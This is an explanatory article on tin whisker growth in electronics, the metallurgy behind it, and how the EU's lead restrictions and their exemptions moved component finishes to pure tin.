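# Tin whisker failures and the shift to lead-free solder

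## What are tin whiskers, and what did lead do in electronics?

Tin whiskers are hair-like metal crystals that grow out of tin coatings on electronic parts. They conduct electricity, so a whisker that reaches a neighboring conductor can cause a short circuit. Engineers began studying them systematically around 1950, and within about a decade they had found that adding a few percent lead to the tin prevents most of the growth. Electronics makers already used tin-lead alloys for other reasons, so much of the industry already had this protection. The European Union's Restriction of Hazardous Substances rules (RoHS) limited lead in most electronics from 1 July 2006, and many manufacturers switched to coatings of pure tin, here meaning tin with less than 0.1% lead.

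### The whisker itself

A typical tin whisker is about a micrometer thick, roughly a seventieth of the width of a human hair, and less than a millimeter long. Some grow much larger. *Tin Whiskers*, a 1998 article by Brusse at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, gives diameters of 0.3 to 10 micrometers and a greatest reported length of more than 4 millimeters. Clemson University's *Electromagnetic Compatibility* pages list lengths of up to 10 millimeters. A whisker may be straight, kinked, hooked or forked, and its outer surface is usually grooved. Each whisker is a single crystal, meaning that its atoms follow one continuous lattice from root to tip.

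Tin whiskers grow from the base, where new tin pushes the older metal outward. The tip keeps the shape it had when it first broke the surface. S. E. Koonce and S. M. Arnold of Bell Telephone Laboratories established this in the early 1950s with electron microscope pictures of whiskers at successive stages of growth.

Whiskers are hard to inspect for because the first one can appear days or years after the coating is applied. Engineers call this wait the incubation time. Clemson University puts the growth rate after that at 0.03 to 9 millimeters a year, so a whisker could take anywhere from twelve days to ten years to cross a gap of 0.3 millimeters. A part can leave the factory with a clean surface, pass every electrical test, and short out long after its maker has stopped inspecting it.

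A whisker is so thin that a small current can melt it. Dunn (1976), in *Whisker Formation on Electronic Materials*, measured whiskers that carried between 22 and 32 milliamperes before they burned out, and Brusse gives about 10 milliamperes as more typical. If the circuit can supply more current than that, the whisker vaporizes and, in ordinary air, the equipment suffers a momentary glitch. Otherwise, the short is permanent. Miniaturization has made whiskers more of a nuisance because conductors now sit closer together and many signals are too weak to clear a short. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship engineering command, noted in a paper on lead-free solder that the stronger signals in older equipment would have burned the whiskers away.

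Engineers sometimes confuse whiskers with dendrites, which are also metal growths that cause shorts. A dendrite is shaped like a fern and spreads across a surface. It needs moisture, which dissolves the metal into ions, and a voltage, which carries those ions from one conductor toward another. A whisker stands out from the surface and needs neither, so it can grow on an unpowered part in a dry drawer. It can also grow in a vacuum, so spacecraft have no natural protection from it.

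Hillocks are much more closely related to whiskers. A hillock is a low, wide bump that forms on a tin surface under the same conditions as a whisker, often on the same coating. Both result from the same metallurgical process, but circuit designers can usually ignore hillocks because they are too short to bridge a gap.

### Solder and finish

The tin whisker problem concerns the finish on components rather than the solder, although public discussion of the change in the law usually refers to "lead-free solder". Solder is the alloy that an assembler melts to join a component to the board. A finish is the thin metal coating that the component maker plates onto terminals, connectors and housings, often long before the part reaches an assembly line. *Metal objects coated with lead alloys* (Bouton, Phipps and Schumacher, 1948), a Bell Laboratories patent filed in 1942, describes coating metal parts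 with a thin layer of tin or tin-rich alloy as a common way to make them easier to solder. The finish also protects the metal underneath from corrosion.

Most of the dangerous whiskers grow from surface finishes. NASA's *Basic Information Regarding Tin Whiskers* describes them as growing from surfaces where tin, especially electroplated tin, is the final finish. When an assembler solders a component with long legs, the molten solder covers the foot of each leg and climbs part of the way up. The original finish remains above that line for the life of the product. An assembler who uses traditional tin-lead solder on a part with a pure tin finish can therefore still leave bare tin a few millimeters from the joint. Solder may never touch most of the surface of connectors, shields and relay cans.

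The solder and the finish on component terminals changed together because a lead-free product has to be free of lead everywhere. Vo and Galyon, engineers at the chipmaker Freescale and at IBM who worked on the industry's whisker tests, wrote that by 2001 it was clear that the terminals would have to be lead-free too, and that the preferred replacement finish was pure tin. The common lead-free solder, made of tin, silver and copper, can also grow whiskers more than 100 micrometers long where it is less than about 25 micrometers thick. But unlike a finish, which is thin everywhere, a solder joint is mostly much thicker than that.

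Platers usually apply a tin finish by hanging the parts in a bath of dissolved tin and passing an electric current through it, which deposits a layer of tin a few micrometers thick. If the bath contains organic compounds called brighteners, the tin comes out shiny, stays shiny in air, and is called bright tin. Without them, it comes out dull, has a coarser structure, and is called matte tin. Both kinds grow whiskers, but Brusse reports that bright tin seems to be worse and attributes this to some influence of the brighteners.

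Under a microscope, both coatings are made up of grains. A grain is a small region in which all the atoms line up in one lattice, and the lattice changes direction at the boundary between one grain and the next. *The Formation of Whiskers on Electroplated Tin Containing Copper* describes a set of tin coatings, made at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with grains about 0.65 micrometers across. That is close to the width of a whisker, because a whisker is in effect one grain that has grown out of the surface.

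In another NIST study, *Whisker and Hillock formation on Sn, Sn–Cu and Sn–Pb electrodeposits* (2005), Boettinger, Johnson and colleagues plated tin, tin-copper and tin-lead onto small bronze beams in layers 3, 7 and 16 micrometers thick. The tin and tin-copper layers had columnar grains, which stood side by side like pillars through the coating, and they grew hillocks and whiskers. The tin-lead layers had equiaxed grains, roughly as wide as they were tall, and their surface moved evenly, without the local outgrowths.

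### What lead was for

People originally added lead to solder for reasons other than preventing whiskers. Pure tin melts at 232 °C. Adding 37% lead lowers the melting point to 183 °C, the lowest of any mixture of the two metals, and the alloy then melts at a single temperature, without a slushy stage. The tin-silver-copper solders that later replaced it melt at about 217 °C. A lower melting point reduces the risk of heat damage to components and circuit boards and gives the assembler more room for error. Tin-lead also wets well: the molten alloy spreads over clean copper and bonds to it instead of beading up as a poorer solder would. Engineers had also used it long enough to know how its joints aged through years of heating, cooling and vibration. A new alloy can match tin-lead's melting point and wetting in a laboratory, but that knowledge of aging takes years of use to acquire.

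In solder, having fewer whiskers was a side benefit of using lead. For surface finishes, however, the NIST paper *The Formation of Whiskers on Electroplated Tin Containing Copper* states that manufacturers used tin-lead "in part because" lead retards whiskers. Some of the people who specified tin-lead coatings knew that lead suppressed whiskers. Others inherited the specification, or chose tin-lead because it soldered well, and got the same protection.

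Some manufacturers used tin plating without lead. Pure tin resists corrosion, solders well and looks good, and Brusse adds that platers liked it because lead in their waste water made disposal more expensive. By 1998, eight years before the European limit on lead took effect, pure tin was already a common finish on commercial components. Whisker failures from before 2006 are therefore unsurprising, and they are evidence about pure tin regardless of who chose it or why.

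### From aircraft radios to a rule about lead

The first documented whisker failures came from cadmium plating, which was used to protect steel and other metals from corrosion. *The Art of Metal Whisker Appreciation* (Panashchenko, 2012) reproduces a NASA list of failures whose first entry, from 1946, is cadmium whiskers on capacitor plates in military equipment. Aircraft radios of the period were tuned with variable capacitors, stacks of thin metal plates separated by narrow air gaps, and a whisker across one gap could disrupt the radio. In 1948, whiskers caused faults in telephone channel filters, which separate the conversations sharing one line. Accounts differ on whether the filters were plated with cadmium or zinc.

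Bell Laboratories, whose parent company had many such filters, began a long program of exposure tests. K. G. Compton, A. Mendizza and Arnold published the first results in 1951, covering the effects of the base metal, plating bath, coating thickness and storage conditions. They found whiskers on zinc, tin and silver as well as cadmium, and even on an aluminum casting alloy. Since switching from one of these platings to another was no obvious solution, the remaining option was to add something to the tin.

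Histories of the subject date Arnold's discovery that lead suppresses tin whiskers to either 1959 or 1966. NASA's *Tin Whisker Literature References* lists two Arnold papers, one on whisker growth on electrical components, from a 1959 conference, and "Repressing the Growth of Tin Whiskers", published in the journal *Plating* in 1966. The 1959 paper already described the benefit of alloying tin with lead, so the finding belongs to that year. The 1966 paper added a long-term test, which Hillman, Pearson and colleagues (2023) summarize as its central result in *The Influence of Element Lead (Pb) Content in Tin Plating on Tin*. In that test, a coating of 99% tin and 1% lead spent twelve years at 95% relative humidity. The test must have begun by about 1954, well before either paper was published.

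Arnold reported that seven elements appeared to affect whisker growth (antimony, cobalt, copper, germanium, gold, lead and nickel) and that lead gave the best results. On the twelve-year samples he found only an occasional whisker. The longest was 20 mils (half a millimeter), long enough to reach the next terminal on a modern circuit board, but he still considered 1% lead satisfactory. In 1974, S. C. Britton of the International Tin Research Institute reviewed twenty years of the institute's observations and broadly agreed with Arnold about lead.

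Later engineers have used a stricter rule. Brusse advised at least 3% lead by weight, and the aerospace industry's standard on whiskers treats any tin alloy with less than 3% as lead-free. Hillman and colleagues, mostly at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, trace that figure to Bell Laboratories tests of the 1950s. To find out whether it could safely be lowered, they plated wires of copper and of Kovar, an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy, with tin containing nominally 0 to 5% lead in steps of 1%. They bent the wires to stress the coating and kept them at 85 °C and 85% humidity for up to 9,000 hours, about a year. Coatings with 3 to 5% lead had significantly fewer whiskers than those with 0 to 2% at all three inspections on Kovar, but only at the last inspection on copper. The team recommended keeping the 3% rule.

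It is unclear why 1% lead was enough in Arnold's experiment. He tested mainly flat samples, which are under less stress than a bent wire, and he left no statistics that would allow a proper comparison. The bent wire is the better guide for practice, since engineers worry most about whiskers at the bends in component legs. Lead reduces the number of whiskers, but neither experiment supports the occasional claim that it eliminates them, and a few of those in Arnold's humid chamber were still long enough to matter.

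For most purposes that was good enough. Ordinary solder contained more than ten times the necessary lead, and buyers worried about finishes could specify tin-lead. NASA's bibliography suggests that research went quiet after Arnold but never quite stopped, although the usual account is that it faded away. Research later revived under pressure, as the industry prepared to give up lead. The bibliography has six entries from the 1960s, fourteen from the 1970s, thirty-one from the 1980s and twenty-nine from 2002 alone, when those preparations were under way. These counts are rough because the list is a working collection and some of its entries have little to do with tin.

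Much of the work published in between was practical. In 1976 Dunn recommended that designers exclude tin, cadmium and zinc finishes from spacecraft and consider tin-lead instead. Other papers in the bibliography deal with relay parts (1978), the finish on integrated circuit terminals (1984) and Air Force radar faults (1986). Theoretical progress was slower. In 1983, 25 years after Arnold had shown that lead suppresses whisker growth, Japanese researchers were still publishing on its role. In 1998 Brusse wrote that there was still no single accepted explanation of how whiskers grow.

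Because adding lead to tin reliably suppressed whiskers, manufacturers had little commercial reason to work out how to tell a safe tin coating from a dangerous one. When customers began asking for whisker data on pure tin finishes around 2001, each set its own requirements. Vo and Galyon report that the industry then had no accepted method for measuring how readily a finish would grow whiskers.

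## Why was lead removed, and was the whisker risk known?

The European Union restricted lead in electronics to keep it out of waste. By 2002, the year before the law passed, whisker specialists had described the whisker problems likely to result. By early 2005, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had received a request to keep lead in some component finishes because of whiskers. The Commission agreed for a narrow class of parts in October 2006, three months after the restriction began. That permission ended in 2010.

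### What the law required

The restriction began with the European Union's *Directive 2002/95/EC* (2003), which required member states to pass laws banning lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of brominated flame retardants in new electrical and electronic equipment from 1 July 2006. It applied to household appliances, computers and telephones, consumer electronics, lighting, power tools, toys and vending machines. Lawmakers left medical devices and monitoring instruments for later, and the directive never covered aircraft, spacecraft or weapons.

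The European Union directive as adopted set no general threshold for lead. Taken literally, it allowed no lead outside a list of exempted uses, which nobody could guarantee because commercial metals contain traces of one another. Lawmakers had left the Commission to decide how much to tolerate. On 18 August 2005, in the first amendment to the directive, the Commission set the limit for lead at 0.1% by weight in each "homogeneous material". The restriction took effect ten and a half months later.

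For finishes, the term "homogeneous material" matters more than the number. The European Union's *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011), which replaced the first directive and is still in force, defines it as a material that is uniform throughout, or that cannot be separated into different materials mechanically, such as by cutting, crushing or grinding. Grinding can remove a tin finish from the copper beneath it, so the finish counts as a separate material, however thin it is.

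On a one-gram component with one square centimeter of plated surface, a finish 5 micrometers thick weighs about 3.7 milligrams. If 3% of the finish is lead, the component contains about 0.11 milligrams of lead, or 0.011% of its total weight. That would be well under the legal limit of 0.1% if the limit applied to the whole component, but it applies to the finish alone, and 3% is thirty times the limit. No finish can therefore meet both the legal limit and the engineers' rule of at least 3% lead. Even the 1% that Arnold considered satisfactory is ten times the limit.

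The 2011 directive, usually called the recast, kept the 0.1% limit and extended it to more equipment. It covered medical devices and monitoring instruments from July 2014, diagnostic laboratory devices from 2016, industrial instruments from 2017, and nearly all other electrical equipment from July 2019. The European Union still excludes military equipment, equipment designed for space, most vehicles and aircraft, large fixed installations, and implanted devices such as pacemakers.

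Many other countries adopted similar restrictions, as In Compliance Magazine's *The Impact of Tin Whisker Formation on Vehicle Electronics* notes, but not all of them banned lead outright. From July 2006, Japan instead required makers of seven kinds of product, including personal computers and televisions, to label any that exceeded the limits. China required similar labeling from March 2007 and set limits only for products on an official list. South Korea applied limits like Europe's from 2008. A company that sold the same model everywhere had to design it to meet the strictest of these rules.

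### The case for removing lead, and the case against

Lead harms the nervous system, even at low doses, and young children are the most vulnerable. The lawmakers described the restricted substances as "scientifically well researched" and focused on what happens to old equipment, without arguing at length that lead is harmful.

On the same day, they adopted a companion directive on collecting and recycling electronic waste. They expected it to help but not to solve the problem, because a good deal of old equipment would still be thrown out with ordinary rubbish. Even equipment sent for recycling would probably pose some risk, partly to the workers who took it apart. The lawmakers concluded that the surest remedy was to replace the hazardous substances in new equipment with safer ones. The European Parliament's *Environment and health*, a summary of the law, gives the aim as protecting soil,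 water and air from pollution. The lawmakers also wanted a single European rule because member states had begun to write different ones, which could obstruct trade.

The directive contains no estimate of how much lead it would keep out of the environment. The amount in finishes was small. *Adaptation to scientific and technical progress under Directive 2002/95/EC* (Gensch, Zangl and colleagues, 2009), a review for the Commission, repeats an industry estimate of 0.1 to 1 milligram of lead in a typical component. For all the finishes on closely spaced component legs in the EU, the same estimate runs from 2 to 2,000 metric tons, a range so wide that it is closer to a guess. A million components at one milligram each contain a kilogram of lead. An old television could contain that much in its picture-tube glass, which lawmakers exempted from the start. Most of the world's lead goes into batteries,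 which come under separate legislation.

The case for banning lead is stronger for solder than for finishes, because a product contains much more solder and more than a third of traditional solder is lead. But replacing it also harms the environment. Tin-silver-copper solder melts at a temperature 34 °C higher than tin-lead, so soldering ovens use more energy, and mining the silver does damage too. Researchers at the University of Tennessee compared the two solders over their whole life cycles for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2005. They found that tin-lead was worse for toxicity to people and aquatic life, but that tin-silver-copper was worse on several other measures, including energy use. Which solder is better overall depends on how much weight one gives to toxicity. The study compared solders, not finishes, so it did not count equipment lost to whiskers.

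The health argument is therefore much stronger for removing lead from electronics in general than for removing the last few percent from a finish. Lawmakers had no separate rule for finishes, and the 0.1% limit applied equally to a milligram of lead on a component's legs and several grams in the solder.

### What specialists knew before the law passed

NASA engineers expected trouble from pure tin before Europe had a law restricting lead in electronics. In an October 1998 presentation, *Re-emergence of an Old Problem with Potentially Catastrophic Consequences*, they predicted that whiskers would become a bigger problem in space as spacecraft builders bought more commercial parts, in which pure tin was already common. They based this forecast on the parts market, not on environmental rules.

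The campaign against lead then pushed the market further toward pure tin. At a 2002 European conference on passive components, Brusse presented a paper with Gary Ewell and Jocelyn Siplon of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs. They reported that the movement to eliminate lead, most active in Japan and the European Union, had already increased the use of pure tin on capacitors, resistors and similar parts. A year later Sudarshan Lal of the connector maker FCI wrote that worries about whiskers in lead-free finishes had become a "nightmare" for the industry. He was concerned about legal liability as well as reliability, especially where conductors sit close together.

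Anyone who followed the whisker literature could have learned the directive's likely effects before it passed. The directive does not mention whiskers, and nothing in it suggests that the lawmakers knew of the risk. It does include a general statement that manufacturers should replace hazardous substances in a way that is compatible with the health and safety of the people who use the equipment. It also allowed the Commission to exempt a particular use if replacing the substance was technically or scientifically impracticable, or if replacing it would probably do more harm than good to the environment, health or consumer safety. Neither ground was well suited to a replacement that works well when new but may fail some years later.

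### The request to keep lead in finishes

Companies that wanted an exemption applied to the Commission, which published the requests and invited comment. According to the U.S. Commercial Service, a consultancy called the Öko-Institut then did most of the technical review. *Exemption Requests Published by the European Commission*, compiled for US exporters, lists 92 requests across five rounds of consultation that closed before July 2006. Some were repeats, and some concerned mercury or cadmium rather than lead. One applicant wanted an exemption for all electronic equipment in which "reliability, durability and longevity" were paramount.

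The first item in the second round, which closed on 11 February 2005, was a request from the computer maker Hewlett-Packard titled "Lead in tin whisker resistant coatings for fine pitch applications". Pitch is the distance from the center of one component leg to the center of the next, and the finer the pitch, the shorter the whisker that can bridge the gap. From this round on, at the latest, the Commission knew that the industry considered whiskers a reason to keep lead.

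NASA's whisker group was following the process. In January 2005, it added links on its *Tin Whisker (and Other Metal Whisker) Homepage* to the European consultation and to a submission requesting an exemption for tin-lead finishes. That month it also linked to an article in the business magazine *Fortune* titled "Tin Whiskers: The Next Y2K Problem?"

The industry disagreed about how serious the problem was. A trade group for component makers, part of the Electronic Industries Alliance, published a statement that proposed tolerable sizes for whiskers and argued that lead in the environment was the greater danger. *Tin whisker debate roars on* (Design News, January 2006) reported that defense and aerospace engineers expected whiskers to become a significant problem for them if they kept buying commercial components after the switch to lead-free. Both groups may have judged correctly for their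 own products. Whiskers have much less time to grow in a telephone that lasts three years than in an aircraft that lasts thirty, and a telephone's failure is much less serious.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Electronics designers grapple with lead-free solder guidelines* describes a 2006 dispute over whether NASA should launch the space shuttle *Discovery*. Executives at the Aerospace Corporation feared that whiskers on the shuttle's flight-control boxes would break off, fall onto circuit boards and cause the loss of the vehicle and its crew. NASA launched on 4 July, three days after the European restriction took effect. The law had not caused those whiskers, because the shuttle's electronics were much older, but the dispute shows how seriously some engineers already took the risk from pure tin.

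The European Commission answered Hewlett-Packard in *Commission Decision 2006/691/EC* (2006), dated 12 October, fifteen weeks after the ban began. The decision allowed lead in the finishes of components, except connectors, with a pitch of 0.65 millimeters or less. The exemption was less useful because it came so late. Component makers had needed to choose their finishes and convert their plating lines well before July. Gensch and colleagues found that fine-pitch parts with lead-free finishes had been on sale since early 2004.

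The exemption came up for review in 2008. Hewlett-Packard and EICTA, a European trade association for technology companies, asked to keep it as a "safety net". They argued that lead-free fine-pitch parts had been in wide use for only about two years, too short a time to expect whisker failures in most conditions. For equipment with a long life or a critical function, they wanted at least seven to ten years of field experience. They also said that keeping the exemption would bring hardly any extra lead into Europe, since almost all the fine-pitch parts shipped there were already lead-free.

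The reviewers countered that replacing lead was clearly practicable, since almost everyone had already done it, and that the law did not allow a general exemption to guard against failures that might or might not occur in several years. They also noted that nobody had reported whisker problems with these parts, which is weak evidence if the applicants were right about when failures would occur. The reviewers accepted that they could not rule out whisker failures in long-lived, safety-critical equipment. For servers and telecommunications networks, they proposed that manufacturers keep using lead finishes under an existing exemption for solder. They reasoned that a finish melts during assembly and becomes part of the solder joint, but this is true only of the part of a component leg that the solder covers.

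The whisker risk was always known, though before 2003 mainly to specialists. From 2005 it was known but discounted, since the Commission had granted the exemption and then let it lapse while aware of the whisker argument. Officials had some grounds for discounting the risk. Component makers were divided, consumer products with the new finishes seemed to be working, and the legal test was whether a substitute existed. That test is badly suited to a slow defect, because the substitute is already in wide use by the time the defect appears.

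The exemption ended on 24 September 2010, except for spare parts for older equipment. The recast, adopted nine months later, added a third ground for exemptions, that "the reliability of substitutes is not ensured". The European Union defines reliability in this context as the probability that equipment with the substitute will work without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Hewlett-Packard and EICTA had said that nobody could yet estimate this probability for whiskers with confidence. The new wording would have strengthened their argument, although an applicant still has to support a request with evidence that others can check.

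### How lead-free parts reached exempt industries

An exemption allows a manufacturer to use lead, but it does not require anyone to supply parts that contain it. Military and aerospace buyers account for roughly 1% of the electronics market or less, and they buy many of the same chips, capacitors and connectors as everyone else. To keep supplying them with parts containing lead, a component maker would have had to run a second plating process, keep separate stock and prevent the two kinds of part from getting mixed up. Most component makers switched all their parts to lead-free finishes instead.

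The exempt industries foresaw that components with finishes containing lead might disappear. The *Joint Lead-Free Solder Test Program for High Reliability Military and Space Applications* (2004), a draft plan for a US military and NASA project, listed this among the risks of staying with tin-lead. It also mentioned possible future laws against lead and a tightening of American reporting rules. The project responded by testing lead-free solder for equipment that no law required to be lead-free.

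Assembly practice added to the pressure to remove lead. Gensch and colleagues reported that manufacturers of high-reliability equipment avoid mixing technologies because they consider a lead finish soldered with lead-free solder a risk in itself. A manufacturer that switches to lead-free solder therefore wants lead-free parts too, even where lead finishes are still legal. Each switch reduced the remaining demand for parts with lead finishes.

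Some buyers had the opposite difficulty because they needed a particular chip that existed only in a leaded version. Several requests sent to the Commission in 2006 came from makers of specialist equipment who depended on older chips with tin-lead on their terminals, including three models of Xilinx programmable chip. Others wanted to use up parts they had bought in a final order before the ban.

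By one 2025 estimate, less than 2% of components still have a lead-based finish. NASA's *Pure Tin Plating Prohibition* still forbids pure tin as a final finish on electronic parts and associated hardware. But pure tin is now the usual finish on the market, so an engineer who wants anything else must find a specialist supplier or have the part recoated. Aerospace companies have since written standards for controlling the whisker risk in pure-tin parts they can no longer avoid.

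### Lead in solder in 2026

European law bans a tin finish with 3% lead but still permits lead in some solder. The most important exemption is for high-melting solder, which is at least 85% lead. Component makers use it inside parts, for example to attach a silicon chip to its base, because the joint must stay solid when an assembler later solders the finished part to a circuit board.

*Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/1802* (2025) renewed this exemption after an assessment concluded that lead-free alternatives would be unavailable, or not reliable enough, for all the relevant uses within the next three years. The European Commission also found that companies were using the exemption widely, sometimes without technical need. It therefore divided the exemption into seven specific uses, including attaching chips, sealing ceramic packages and connecting parts of certain lamps. The old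 general entry stays valid alongside the new ones for their first year so that companies can report any use the list has missed.

The main entries for lead in solder, in the text in force since 1 July 2026, are these:

| Use | Expiry date in the text |
|---|---|
| High-melting solder, general entry | 30 June 2027 |
| High-melting solder, seven specific uses | 31 December 2027 |
| Solder and finishes close to the magnets of MRI scanners and particle-therapy machines | 30 June 2027 |
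| Solder connecting larger or older-generation chips to the carrier inside "flip chip" packages | 21 July 2021 |
| Solder for servers, data storage and telecommunications networks | None given |
| Solder for very thin copper wires in power transformers | None given |
| Solder in portable emergency defibrillators | None given |

An exemption may still be valid after its expiry date, because it continues while the Commission considers any renewal request that arrived in time. The exemption for high-melting solder was due to end for most equipment in July 2021. Companies applied for renewal in 2020, the Commission decided in September 2025, and lead stayed legal in the meantime. Companies must apply at least 18 months before an exemption expires, so the deadline for the seven specific uses was the end of June 2026.

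For computers, telecommunications and consumer equipment, the recast limited exemptions with no listed expiry date to five years from 21 July 2011, unless the Commission renewed them. The 2009 reviewers had wanted the exemption for servers and networks to cover lead finishes, but that exemption reached its five-year limit in July 2016, and the annex records no renewal.

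## How does a tin coating grow a whisker?

Most researchers think a tin coating grows whiskers because it is under compressive stress, a squeezing force within the metal. On copper, most of that stress develops as copper atoms slowly move into the tin and react with it to form the intermetallic compound Cu6Sn5, which takes up more room than the tin it replaces. The surrounding tin cannot spread sideways because it sticks firmly to the copper, and a thin skin of tin oxide keeps it from rising evenly. Tin atoms instead move along the boundaries between grains to a few grains where the pressure is lower, collect there, and push those grains out of the surface as whiskers.

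Researchers have measured most of these steps, some as they happened. Much of the evidence comes from Brown University, where Eric Chason, Allan Bower and their colleagues have combined measurements of tin coatings with computer models.

### How the reaction squeezes the tin

At room temperature, copper atoms are more mobile than tin atoms where the two metals meet, so the copper-tin compound grows mainly into the tin. Tin that fills 7.4 cubic centimeters by itself becomes 10.7 cubic centimeters of compound after combining with copper, an increase of about 44%, calculated from volumes in *Analysis of Pressure-Induced Whisker Nucleation and Growth in Thin Sn Films* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

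That figure is an upper limit, which applies if copper atoms move in among tin atoms that stay in place. Boettinger and colleagues calculated that the compound takes up 5.6% less space than the combined volume of the copper and tin that formed it. The two figures are compatible because much of the space the copper atoms leave behind is in the copper layer, where it does little to relieve compression in the tin above. Researchers still debate the exact expansion, but the NIST team's analysis supported the view that a growing layer of compound compresses the remaining tin.

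The reaction slows down as it proceeds, because copper atoms have to pass through the existing compound to reach fresh tin. The thickness of the compound, d, follows the equation

d = √(Bt)

where t is the time since plating and B is a constant that depends on temperature. Boettinger and colleagues give two values of B for room temperature. The lower, 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ square centimeters per second, is an extrapolation from experiments at 109 to 220 °C. The higher, 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁵, comes from unpublished NIST measurements at room temperature. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the two values give

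√(4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ cm = 1.2 micrometers

√(1.76 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 3 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ cm = 2.3 micrometers

When the team cut through coatings about a year old, they found a compound layer 1.5 to 2.5 micrometers thick, which agrees reasonably well with the equation. Because the thickness grows with the square root of time, the layer reaches half its one-year thickness in three months and double its one-year thickness in four years. The equation holds only while the compound is much thinner than the tin and the copper, so it cannot describe a thin finish over decades.

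Slightly less than a third of the compound's volume is space that the tin did not occupy before. A year's growth of 1.2 to 2.3 micrometers of compound therefore adds the equivalent of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometers of material, or 7 to 14% of the original coating on a finish 5 micrometers thick. Tin can shrink elastically by only about 0.03% before it starts to deform permanently, so nearly all of the expansion must end in permanent movement of tin.

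### Measuring stress from a bend

No gauge fits inside a coating this thin, so researchers measure how much the coating bends the plate beneath it. A coating under compression pushes outward against the plate, and the coated side bulges. Stoney's equation converts the bend into a stress:

σ = MH²κ / (6h)

Here σ is the average stress in the coating, h is the coating's thickness, H is the plate's thickness, and κ is the curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. M is the plate's stiffness when it bends in two directions at once. The only property of the tin in the equation is its thickness, which is useful because the stiffness and strength of a plated layer are hard to know. The equation is accurate only when the coating is much thinner than the plate.

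The NIST beams were 20 millimeters long and 152 micrometers thick, with a stiffness M of 216 gigapascals. If a 3-micrometer tin coating on such a beam is under a compressive stress of 12 megapascals (MPa), roughly 120 times atmospheric pressure, the equation gives a radius of about 23 meters, which means the free end of the beam moves about 9 micrometers. Boettinger and colleagues measured such movements by refocusing a microscope on the tip. More recent experiments use a row of parallel laser beams, because a curved surface changes the spacing between their reflections.

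The method gives only the average stress over the whole coating, although the stress can differ from one grain to the next. It also measures the bending caused by every layer on the plate, including the copper and the compound. The Brown group therefore measured the curvature before and after dissolving the tin, and the difference gave the stress in the tin alone.

### Compound, stress and whiskers on the same coatings

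Many earlier studies had measured compound growth, stress or whiskers, but their results were hard to combine because the coatings differed in thickness, grain size and plating conditions. In *Understanding the Correlation Between Intermetallic Growth, Stress Evolution, and Sn Whisker Nucleation* (2010), Jadhav, Buchovecky and colleagues measured all three on matching samples. They plated tin 1,450, 2,900 or 5,800 nanometers thick onto a 600-nanometer layer of copper on silicon, and made eight samples of each thickness.

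They watched one sample of each thickness continuously with a video camera. Light from a low angle made anything that stuck out of the surface appear as a bright spot, and software counted the spots over an area of about a square millimeter. At intervals over five days, they took the other samples and dissolved the tin that had not yet reacted. The loss in weight gave the amount of tin that had remained, and therefore the amount that had gone into the compound. The change in curvature gave the stress. Whiskers and hillocks looked the same on camera, but inspection under an electron microscope showed that slightly more than half of the spots were hillocks. The counts below include both.

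The compound grew throughout the five days, but more and more slowly. On the thinnest coatings it reached the equivalent of a layer about 300 nanometers thick, close to the 280 nanometers that the higher NIST value of B predicts for that time. The stress in the tin started as slight tension (pulling), then became compressive and leveled off while the compound kept growing. Few whiskers or hillocks appeared during the first 10 to 15 hours. Their number then rose quickly, at about the time the stress leveled off.

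The majority account predicts this order of events, but the compound forms at the bottom of the coating and whiskers come out of the top. To find out how the stress reaches the top, the team simulated a coating of six-sided columnar grains, with compound expanding at the foot of the grain boundaries. When the simulated tin could deform only inside its grains, the stress stayed close to the compound, and the upper half of the coating had almost none. When tin atoms could also move along the grain boundaries, the stress spread through the full thickness and leveled off near 12 MPa, which agreed well with the measurements on the 1,450-nanometer coating.

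Whiskers and hillocks were rare. After five days the thickest coating had about one for every 1,250 grains, and the two thinner coatings had about one for every 2,225. But the thinner coatings had more per square millimeter, because their grains are smaller and there are many more of them. The count per grain is more useful for understanding how whiskers start, while the count per area matters more for protecting component legs.

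### Why more compound did not mean more stress

The thicker coatings formed more compound but had less stress, so stress did not simply follow the amount of compound. Jadhav and colleagues attribute both results largely to grain size, which increased roughly with the square root of the coating's thickness. Compound grew faster under larger grains. The team could not establish why, but they suspected that the crossing from copper into tin was the slow step. Larger grains also seem to let tin creep more easily, which relieves stress. This explanation for the lower stress is partly a guess, because the simulations predicted nearly the same stress for every thickness from 1.5 to 9 micrometers.

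Creep also explains why the stress stops rising while the reaction continues. In the model that Jain and colleagues fitted to later Brown measurements, the rate of creep inside the grains rises with the eighth power of the stress. If the compound began to form twice as fast, the stress would need to rise by only about 9% for creep to keep up. The steady stress in a coating therefore depends mainly on how easily its tin flows and only weakly on how fast the compound forms.

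Whiskers relieved very little of the stress. In related work on vapor-deposited tin, the Brown researchers measured whisker lengths and added up the volumes. After 21 days, the whiskers contained as much tin as an even layer 3 nanometers thick. The compound that forms in a comparable period has about 500 times that volume. About a third of the compound's volume is expansion, so the whiskers had taken up less than 1% of the expansion. Creep accounted for nearly all of the rest, slightly thickening the coating.

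A growing whisker relieves stress in the tin close to it, but the coating as a whole, which researchers often describe as relieving its stress through whiskers, would be in much the same state without it. This makes whiskers harder to prevent, because a small fraction of the moving tin is enough to form one that can cross a gap. Jadhav and colleagues concluded that slowing the reaction would do little to slow whisker growth unless the reaction became much slower.

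### Why only a few grains rise

The oxide stops tin atoms from leaving through the top of every grain boundary. If they could, the coating would thicken evenly and the stress would disappear. In a 2010 conference talk, *How do whiskers and hillocks grow in Pb-free Sn coatings?*, Chason, Jadhav and colleagues reported that the stress in the tin fell at once when they removed the oxide with an ion beam in a vacuum. The stress also relaxes quickly during plating, before any oxide has formed, whenever the current stops.

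Grain shape also affects whisker growth. The coating is squeezed sideways, so the pressure is highest on vertical grain boundaries. It is almost zero on horizontal boundaries, because the coating is free to rise, and intermediate on sloping ones. Atoms tend to move from boundaries under high pressure to boundaries under low pressure. In a coating of columnar grains, nearly all the boundaries are vertical, so the atoms have few places to go, far fewer than in a tin-lead coating.

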